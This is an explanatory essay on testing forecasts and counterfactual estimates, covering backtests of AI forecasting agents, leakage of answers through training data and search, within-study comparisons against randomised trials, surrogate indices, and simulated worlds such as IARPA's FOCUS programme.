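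By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly that far, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. One death in 270 million miles would also be only about twice as likely if the cars were 82% less deadly than humans as it would if they were equally deadly. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over 30 times as far as Waymo's cars had, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%.

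An adviser could reasonably start by assuming that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, since many of the same mistakes cause both, but the ratio of deaths to injuries could differ for driverless cars. Human drivers kill people by speeding, drinking and falling asleep, which driverless cars don't do. But thousands of cars running the same software could all make the same rare mistake on the same day, and the record of minor collisions over millions of miles might contain no sign of it. Engineers can look for such mistakes in simulation without waiting for the cars to drive more miles, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches real driving.

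## Backtesting: checking a method against answers already known

The council can't wait until 2046 to learn how well an adviser judges epidemics, but it could test her on past ones. A backtest tests a forecaster or method on cases whose answers the testers know but withhold. A forecaster sees only the information available at some past date and predicts what followed. To test a method for estimating what would have happened without a programme, researchers set aside a randomised trial's control group, run the method on other data, and compare its estimate with the trial's.

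Human forecasters are hard to test on past events, such as the covid pandemic, because they can't forget what happened. Language models seem easier to test this way because their training text ends at some date, and their developers rely heavily on backtests.

### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, runs a series of backtests called Bench to the Future and refers to the exercise as pastcasting. For the second edition, AI agents (language models that can search the web and read pages) used 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, to write 14,073 questions about what would happen between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Other agents threw out the questions that were vague, trivial or hard to check, which left 1,499 (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). In January 2026 agents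 looked up what had happened. A human expert rechecked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes.

The company also saved about 10,100 web pages per question on average. A forecasting agent can search only these pages, so it can take the test months later without seeing the outcome, and a new agent can take the same test.

One question was whether Nigerian university staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of December. A two-week warning strike had just begun, and a union leader was promising that the next one would be total. An agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several runs, gave 30%, partly because negotiations were going well. No such strike took place, so the Brier scores were 0.52 for the agent and 0.09 for FutureSearch's system. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*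 (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.130 and 0.119 respectively over the 1,367 questions that both answered. About 29% of the original questions resolved as yes, and a forecaster who gave 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

The questions in the third edition are set as of late April or May 2026. There were 1,907 when the company wrote *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), and there are now 2,386, made up of 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numerical ones. These are some results from June to August 2026. The score for numerical questions is a generalisation of the Brier score, and lower is better for both scores.

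| Agent | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined system | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

The comparison between companies is rough, because GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning effort and the Claude models at a very high one.

Backtesting lets developers get about 1,900 graded answers within hours of changing an agent, at roughly $1 a question. A live tournament would take months and use different questions the next time. But developers risk tuning the agent to this set of questions. FutureSearch acknowledges this and treats live tournaments as the real test. Its agent came second of 284 entrants in the summer 2026 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, so its skill does not come only from fitting the benchmark.

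### When the answer is in the training data

A model whose training text contains the answers may reproduce them instead of forecasting. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to ignore everything after a cutoff date prevents this, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The models did far better on events that their training text covered than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The models' written reasoning usually contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

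The later questions could have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September, did worse, at 0.204, even though it was slightly better on questions too recent for either model's training text to cover.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can improve a model's score. Suppose the model would forecast 30% without any knowledge of the outcome, and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to 0.12. Halving the error removes three-quarters of the penalty because the penalty is the square of the error.

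The usual check for leaks is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't identify a leak. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which none of them could have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones. A model has better background knowledge of the months just after its cutoff than of later months, and this produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores can distinguish this effect from a leak.

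One way to separate the effect of leaked answers from that of stale background knowledge is to compare the suspect model with a second model whose training stopped before any of the questions. Suppose the suspect model's average Brier score is 0.06 better on events before its cutoff than on events after it, and the second model's is 0.05 better on the same older events. If background knowledge goes stale equally fast for both, only 0.01 of the difference comes from leaked answers. That assumption can fail, particularly if the second model is too weak to make use of recent news. Using methods of this kind, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check.

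FutureSearch faced this problem with Claude Opus 5, whose training text runs to May 2026. The company asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got all five wrong. The model's lead over other models was also no larger on questions closest to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie's proof makes this second check weak, but the failed recall questions are independent evidence. FutureSearch still can't rule out that fresher background knowledge helped. In the second edition, Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' starting date.

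Economic questions carry a subtler risk because statistical agencies revise their figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that language models mix the first published figures with later revisions. A model asked to forecast from a past month's data may therefore use figures that nobody had at the time.

### Leaks through search

Many backtests let a model search the live web and rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 393 Metaculus questions. Google's filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

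Some of these pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database from 2017 passed a 2021 filter but listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old but had a sidebar of recent headlines. An omission can also leak the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that there was no war by 2024.

The effect on scores is large. El Lahib and colleagues gave a model 93 questions about events after its training cutoff. With only clean pages, it scored 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer itself, it scored 0.11, which on its own would make the model look like an excellent forecaster.

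Saved pages remove most of this problem. But FutureSearch's search tool runs a live Google search and then returns only the results it has saved, so today's page rankings affect what an agent reads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show why this might matter. When they searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before covid.

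### Questions written with hindsight

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone in 2025 backtests a forecaster on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the testers already have an answer in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could work out the answers this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and at least 10% in another.

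Writing questions from old news articles creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a set is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before it happened, so a model that recognises the style can safely answer yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set, without giving it any news, and it got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

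FutureSearch avoids most of this by writing its questions before anyone knows the answers and giving each one a deadline by which the answer could be either yes or no. But someone then has to wait for the deadline, so a set of 20-year questions written in 2026 would be ready for use in 2046.

### Models that stop at a date

To backtest a method over the past few decades, researchers need a forecaster that has never read about that period. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes such models for Polish, lists others with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024.

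Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one of the largest such models, talkie, on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable it rated the wording. It rated descriptions of events after 1930 as more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the ratings levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but it doesn't yet test forecasting. All the events on the list happened, so the test can't show whether the model would have told them apart from events that didn't, and unfamiliar words may explain part of the difference in ratings.

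The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. The first answer may not show bad judgement, since a sensible person in 1930 could also have thought the war unlikely. Judging talkie's forecasts would require it to give probabilities on many questions, including some about wars that never happened.

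Collections of old text can also contain later information. Talkie, for example, has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year the series began. Such leaks seem rare. On a test of historical events, the model correctly explained and dated only about 0.1% of those after its cutoff. But it got only 6.2% of the earlier events right, which it was supposed to know, so its failure on a later event is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Talkie did better, with 34.5% of the events before its cutoff.

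Models with recent cutoffs have been more useful, mostly in finance. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared investment strategies based on date-limited models with strategies based on models trained on later data. The later data lowered returns in 56 of 65 combinations of market and model. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) found that portfolios from date-limited models did almost as well as those from models trained on later data. Excluding later data therefore need not reduce accuracy much, at least in predicting markets.

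Better models from 1930 would still have only four complete, non-overlapping 20-year periods to forecast. A forecaster could answer thousands of questions about those periods, but a single world war or pandemic would affect many of the answers at once.

### Testing a counterfactual method against a trial

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a programme, but a randomised trial can estimate it on average. Researchers can therefore use trial results to backtest methods meant for cases without a trial.

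The economist Robert LaLonde introduced the test in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the 1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme, gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and school dropouts. It chose participants at random from eligible applicants. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without a trial would have had to do. The table gives the results for men, in 1982 dollars.

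| Comparison group | Participants' 1978 earnings minus the group's | After adjusting for age, schooling and race |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | +$886 | +$798 |
| Men in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,578 | −$8,067 |
| Men in the Current Population Survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 |

The survey comparisons make a programme that probably raised earnings look disastrous, because the men in the surveys had much better prospects to begin with. LaLonde also tried narrower comparison groups and more elaborate statistical models. Some of the resulting estimates came close to the trial's and others were far off. The standard statistical checks didn't reliably identify the accurate ones, so an evaluator without the trial could not have known which to believe. The trial's estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,800.

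Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, reached a more hopeful result with the same data. They kept only the men whose earnings were known for two years before the programme. The trial's estimate for these men was $1,794. They then matched each participant with survey men who had a similar estimated probability of taking part, based on background and past earnings. Matching gave estimates of about $1,700 with one survey and $1,600 with the other. But Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that this success depended heavily on which men and variables the analysis included.

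Hindsight can bias this test too, because anyone who works with LaLonde's data today knows the trial's result and can keep adjusting a method until its estimate matches. An accurate estimate is stronger evidence for a method if its users committed to it before seeing the trial's result.

Researchers now call such tests within-study comparisons. *Nonexperimental versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts* (Glazerman, Levy and Myers, 2003) reviewed 12 of them, all on job training, welfare and employment programmes. The nonexperimental estimates were sometimes close to the trial results but often missed by enough to matter for policy, and averaging many estimates did not reliably remove the error.

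*Three Conditions under Which Experiments and Observational Studies Produce Comparable Causal Estimates* (Cook, Shadish and Wong, 2008) reviews 12 newer comparisons, most of them outside job training, and reports better results. Observational methods gave estimates comparable to those from experiments when a programme admitted everyone on one side of a cutoff score and researchers compared people just above and just below it. They also did so when researchers matched whole groups, such as schools, on earlier measurements of the outcome, especially within the same area, and when it was clear how people had entered the programme.

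A method can give the wrong answer even with a lot of data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, where analysts can draw on detailed records of each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase from advertising was 5% in the experiments, but a modern machine-learning method estimated 24% and a method that matched similar users estimated 64%.

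### What a pass would tell the council

Passing a backtest is evidence that a forecaster or method does well on questions like those in the test, as long as the world still works as it did when the questions were set. This evidence helps the council to different degrees with the preschool figures and the epidemic.

Backtesting helps most with the claim that 40% of the children would otherwise have gone without preschool. If an adviser reached that figure by comparing the town with similar neighbours, and the same method had come within 10 percentage points of the answer in lotteries for preschool places elsewhere, the council could treat the figure as between 30% and 50%. The break-even chance of an epidemic would then be between 1.5% and 2.5%. But towns hold lotteries when they have more applicants than places, and families there may have fewer alternatives than families in this town, so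 the method could be wrong here even if it was accurate there.

The gain of 0.5 units over a lifetime is harder to test. Children from the preschool experiments of the 1960s are now in their sixties, so researchers can check whether a method applied to their early results would have predicted their later lives. But there were few such experiments, and the children who didn't attend the preschools usually stayed at home, whereas many of today's would attend another preschool. Tests like Bench to the Future cover weeks or months, and even over those periods, how far ahead a question looks can affect the results. Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with two sets of software on yes-or-no questions 30 days ahead, but noticeably worse with one than the other at 60 days.

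For the epidemic, the council needs to know whether the 20-year chance is above 2%, and ordinary backtests are poor at detecting such small differences. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance to events that really have a 1% chance, the average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0004, a tenth of the smallest difference that Liptay and colleagues say their test can detect. A dedicated test with 1,000 independent events of this kind could reveal the error, because about 10 would happen rather than the 30 forecast. FutureSearch plans to add more questions about unlikely events. Most of them will have to concern events that are individually unlikely but common as a class, such as resignations and bankruptcies, and a forecaster can be good at predicting those without knowing much about viruses. Even a test with many questions about the summer of 2026 would provide only one observation of whether a severe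 epidemic arrives.

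## Short-horizon surrogates for long-term effects

The council will have spent its money long before anyone knows whether a preschool place is worth 0.5 units over a lifetime, but within a year or two it could know whether the places raised children's test scores. Test scores would then serve as a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a late one. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, for example when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome, and which assumptions must hold for that prediction to be right.

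### How the index works

The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment, such as a lottery for preschool places held two years ago. Researchers know which children won a place (W = 1) and which lost (W = 0), their background, such as their parents' education (X), and their early outcomes, such as test scores (S). They don't know the children's adult earnings (Y), because the children are six. The other dataset consists of older records on people who are now adults, which include X, S and Y but don't show who went to preschool.

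The researchers then take three steps:

1. In the older records, they estimate average earnings for people with given early outcomes and a given background. This prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
2. They use it to predict the earnings of every child in the experiment.
3. They subtract the average prediction for the lottery's losers from the average for its winners.

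In symbols, the estimated effect is

E[μ(S(1), X) − μ(S(0), X)],

averaged over the children in the experiment, where S(1) and S(0) are a child's potential early outcomes with and without a place. If the prediction is a straight-line formula, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the formula and adding up the results. Suppose preschool raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and in the older records a score one standard deviation higher goes with earnings 10% higher. The index then gives an effect on earnings of 0.2 × 10% = 2%.

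This equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment. Among children with the same background, who gets a place has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without one. A fair lottery guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. Among children with the same background and early outcomes, those who went to preschool earn no more or less than those who didn't. This normally requires preschool to affect earnings only through the surrogates.
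- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P is the dataset a person belongs to. People with the same background and early outcomes have the same distribution of earnings in both datasets.

### Why the data can't test surrogacy

To test surrogacy, researchers would compare the earnings of winners and losers who had the same test scores. They would need to know both who won and what those people earned, but the experiment has no earnings data and the older records don't show who won. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in these two datasets. They also show that if the late outcome can take any value, then without surrogacy the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

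Suppose preschool also teaches children to get on with other people, which the tests don't measure, and that this adds 1.5% to their earnings. Or suppose that long days in crowded classrooms make some children more disruptive, and that this lowers earnings by 3%.

| Unmeasured path | Effect the index gives | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Social skills, +1.5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Disruptive behaviour, −3% | 2% | −1% |

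Both datasets could look the same in all three cases. If the adviser's estimate of 0.5 units is based on the 2%, and benefits are proportional to earnings, the break-even chance of an epidemic is 2% in the top row and 3.5% in the middle row. In the bottom row the preschool places do harm, so the council should prefer the stockpile however unlikely an epidemic is.

Measuring more early outcomes helps. If the researchers had also recorded social skills, the index could have included the extra 1.5%. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. Clicks on an informative advert may predict purchases well, but a misleading advert can attract just as many clicks and sell nothing. An index that also counts time spent on the seller's website is less likely to overestimate the misleading advert's sales.

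Surrogacy can fail even if preschool affects earnings only through test scores. Having rich parents may raise both a child's scores and their later earnings, so part of the 10% may not be caused by the scores. If half of it comes from family wealth, the true effect of preschool is 1%. Researchers can adjust for wealth if the records include it, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases where such factors are unmeasured. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another reason the estimate can be too large. If schools used to put high scorers into better classes, the earnings predicted from scores include the benefit of those classes, which children in the new programme may never get.

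The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts* gives an example based on the economist David McKenzie's work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. In the example, which uses some invented numbers, 30% of the women always work, 50% never do, and 20% work only while they receive a subsidy. During the subsidy, 50% of the subsidised women work, compared with 30% of the others. In older records, from before the subsidy, women who worked at 23 were still working at 30. An index based on those records therefore predicts that the subsidy will raise employment at 30 by 20 percentage points. The true effect is zero, because the extra workers stop when the subsidy does. McKenzie would have more confidence in an index that used several rounds of data, including some from after the subsidy ended.

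### The California test

Athey and colleagues checked the index much as LaLonde had checked other methods, by comparing its estimate with the result of a real trial. The trial tested GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 1.2 points.

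Athey and colleagues then tried to use Riverside's early data to recover the 6.4 points. They took the older records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares using the index with assuming that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
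| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true figure. The early effect alone was nearly twice that figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year data did. Athey and colleagues report that it reduced standard errors by 35%, but the figures in their table, 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the nine-year data, imply a reduction of about half.

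The index can give a more precise estimate than the outcome itself because it leaves out most of the variation caused by illness, luck and the local economy. These partly determine whether someone has a job in year seven, and they make a trial's result noisier. Leaving this variation out is harmless if surrogacy holds, because the programme then has no effect on it. But the small standard error covers only chance and doesn't account for the possibility that surrogacy fails. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

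The test was easier than it sounds because the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six used as inputs to the index. Those six contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6 ÷ 36), so the index had to predict only the other 4.4. Athey and colleagues also knew the true effect when they judged six quarters to be enough. An evaluator who had stopped after two quarters would have reported about half the true effect and couldn't have detected the error.

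Because the full data existed, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed the test with six quarters of surrogates, since participants and controls with the same background and early outcomes differed by only 0.4 points in long-run employment, well within chance. Comparability failed, since employment was 1.1 points lower among people in Riverside than among similar people in the other three places. The estimate was still accurate, perhaps because a gap that is the same for participants and controls cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

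### Nine trials in poorer countries

One success in California is weak evidence. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years and covered programmes including cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. Bernard and colleagues built each index from the trial's own control group, which should make comparability less of a problem than in California.

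The index's estimates were too low by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is about half the average true effect of 0.105. The errors also varied a lot, and their typical size was about 0.10, almost as large as the average effect.

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. The surrogates probably missed some of the ways the programmes worked, and the missed effects tended to go in the same direction as the measured ones. Deworming, for example, might raise income through social and emotional skills as well as through schooling. The statistical methods also understated how well people in the programmes did, because methods that minimise prediction error pull estimates towards the average.

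The index usually underestimates the long-term effect, so Bernard and colleagues suggest reading it as a reasonable lower bound. That bound would be unreliable for a single programme, because nearly three in ten estimates would be too high if the errors follow a bell curve.

The index's standard errors averaged 52% of the trials', so a researcher who has the late outcomes might still prefer the index if the trial was small and noisy. But on these figures, the index's average squared error is lower than the trial's only when the trial's standard error is above about 0.12, which is more than the average effect.

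Errors should grow with the time between the surrogates and the late outcome, but the nine trials are inconclusive. The typical error grew by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year, depending on the analysis, and neither figure was statistically significant. The data are consistent with both no growth and growth of almost 0.02 a year, which over a decade would come to nearly twice the average effect. The sample probably makes the index look more accurate than it is, because researchers tend to run long follow-ups where early effects were large and looked likely to last, and those effects are the easiest to predict.

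If the adviser's 0.5 units came from an index that missed half the effect, the true gain would be 1 unit and the break-even chance of an epidemic would be 4%. But to make that correction, the council would have to assume that preschool in its town resembles cash grants and deworming in much poorer places.

### A better surrogate and more deaths

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Drugs that suppress extra beats therefore looked like an obvious way to save lives, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the trial (CAST) was designed to find out whether these drugs saved lives.

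CAST gave either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked as judged by the surrogate. But after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch. The difference is about five extra deaths for every 100 patients treated. The investigators could not say how the drugs were killing people. This is a real example of the bottom row of the preschool table, because harm through a path that the surrogate didn't measure outweighed whatever good the suppression did.

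People can also generalize too far from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result to several kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

### A library of surrogates

Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy is open to question in any single study. In response, they propose building a public library of surrogate indices that records, for each kind of programme, the smallest set of early outcomes that has matched long-term results. If six quarters of employment data predicted the nine-year effects of many job programmes, an evaluator would have good reason to trust the same measure for the next one. This is like scoring a flood-estimation method across thousands of river gauges when nobody can score the estimate for one river.

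Large websites are in the best position to compare short-run and long-run effects, because many of them run more than 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned. Short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But effects can reverse. When Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

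The experts generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class as those used to build it. An index built from notification tests could be badly misleading about a change to search rankings, and even for notifications it goes out of date. People can also game an index. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can raise the surrogate by sending every user a notification on day 7, without improving anything. A council that paid preschools by test scores would similarly give them a reason to raise scores without improving children's long-term outcomes.

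Past experiments are also a biased sample, because companies quickly stop tests that are going badly. A library of them would therefore have little data on harmful changes, which are the most important ones to recognise. An index learned only from experiments also requires at least as many long experiments as it has surrogates, and many companies haven't run that many. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), which studies how to learn long-term effects from a stock of past experiments, adds that comparability assumes the same relationship holds across data that may vary greatly.

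There is little long-term evidence for testing surrogates in preschool research. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, cite a 2015 review of early-childhood programmes that found only one randomised evaluation with long-term employment results. The American preschool experiments of the 1960s would add a few more cases, but not enough to show which early outcomes work as surrogates for today's programmes.

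Medicine already has such a list. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* gives the surrogates that drug companies can propose for trials. It warns that a surrogate suitable for one drug may not suit another, and it omits surrogates that supported an early approval but then failed in a confirmatory trial.

The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*, reports that researchers looked for published meta-analyses linking 37 of the listed surrogates, all for chronic diseases, to how patients fared, and found none for 22 of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, drug developers treat the listed surrogates as accepted regardless of the evidence for them, and the agency should publish how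 strong that evidence is.

Later trials don't always measure the long-term outcome. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug based on a promising surrogate while it gathers more evidence. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes 19 products that later received regular approval. Ten of them did so on surrogate measures again, and seven products used the same measure as the first time. A library of surrogates built this way would grow without showing whether they predict long-term outcomes.

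### Lifetimes and disasters

Even a well-kept library would cover only about a decade of effects. The California data run for nine years, and eight of the nine development trials ended within 12 years. The council's preschool children will still be working in the 2070s, well beyond the period the library would cover.

To link test scores at age five to earnings at 60, researchers need records of people who were five at least 55 years ago. Those people had different schools and job markets from today's children. If a standard deviation of test scores raised their earnings by 10% but will raise today's children's earnings by only 5%, a preschool effect estimated at 2% from the older data is really 1%. Nobody can measure the new figure until today's children have grown up. Researchers could instead combine estimates for shorter periods, using recent data for ages 5 to 18 and older data for 18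 to 40 and 40 to 60. But each link needs its own surrogacy assumption, and the errors multiply. If each of the three links captured 60% of the effect passing through it, the whole chain would capture about 22%.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the standard index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does, and is generally biased for a treatment that continues. In two experiments with over a million WeChat users each, the extended version it proposes cut the bias by about 60% compared with simpler forecasts. The standard index suits the children in the preschool lottery, because their treatment ends after a year. It suits a permanent programme less well, because primary schools might change what they teach once every child has been to preschool.

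The index doesn't work for the epidemic, because the older records have to include cases where the late outcome occurred. If no town in the records has ever had a severe epidemic, average epidemic deaths are zero whatever the towns' early measurements were. The index then predicts zero deaths with or without the stockpile, and so gives the stockpile no value, however many deaths it would prevent. Researchers could use smaller outbreaks instead, if they were willing to assume that what predicts those also predicts the worst ones.

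Surrogates can still show whether a remedy is likely to work. The FDA accepts antibody levels as evidence for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu because a similar immune marker has tracked protection in trials such as those of seasonal flu vaccines. The council could test how well its masks filter particles, whether stored drugs keep their strength, and how quickly staff could hand them out. The results could change the estimate that the stockpile would save 10,000 units in an epidemic. If they cut the estimate to 5,000, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 4%, and the council would still need someone to judge whether the chance of an epidemic is above 4%.

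## Simulated worlds, where alternatives and disasters can be replayed

Suppose a programmer built a simulation of the council's town, with its children, schools and epidemics. A forecaster could study the simulated town up to the evening of the vote and predict what would follow from each decision. The programmer would save the simulation at that point, then run it from the saved copy twice, once with the preschool places and once with the stockpile. Both futures would have happened in the simulation, so the programmer could score both predictions.

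A replay can show what would have happened in a single case, which *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes from the effect an action has in general. Suppose a recording shows another car pulling out of a side street. A prediction of what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated has to include that car, because it would have pulled out anyway. The driving simulator CARLA can replay the same scene with the new action to check the prediction. A simulated drug trial could likewise simulate each patient with and without the drug and count how many the drug killed, which no real trial can do.

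If the simulation includes chance events, researchers can redraw them and run the same starting point many times. Suppose a severe epidemic strikes in 300 out of 10,000 runs of 20 years each. The probability in that world is about 3%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, so a forecaster who said 1% wrongly put the risk below the council's 2% threshold. A single run would probably not have revealed her mistake, because 97% of the runs contain no epidemic, and in those a forecast of 1% scores better than the correct 3%.

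### IARPA's FOCUS programme

Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that some other method would have prevented it. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, notes that little research had measured whether such claims are accurate, so there was little evidence that agencies were learning the right lessons. IARPA planned to start the FOCUS programme in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations to test methods of counterfactual forecasting.

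Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, which used four simulations: Civilization V, a strategy game; ReconBlindChess, a chess variant; CritterWorld, a model of how species spread; and PurplePox, an epidemic on a fictional island.

In one Civilization game played entirely by the computer, the Inca were by far the strongest power by turn 500. Forecasters read a 57-page report on the game and estimated what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. They had data from 50 other games, but they couldn't use machine learning or run the altered game. Tetlock, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* that this put them in much the same position as real analysts.

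Four teams competed. The winners were 30 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on real political questions, who scored 0.6 standard deviations better than a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. Members of the public who followed a structured process that the company Raytheon BBN designed scored 0.37 standard deviations better than the students. A team from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students.

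PurplePox was the hardest simulation. Forecasters saw data from one county and had to predict how the outbreak would have gone across the whole island if schools had closed early. Epidemiologists who had advised the superforecasters also made predictions, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers told Quartz that they were "way off". Tetlock says that some people who knew the game Civilization well also made poor forecasts about it, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

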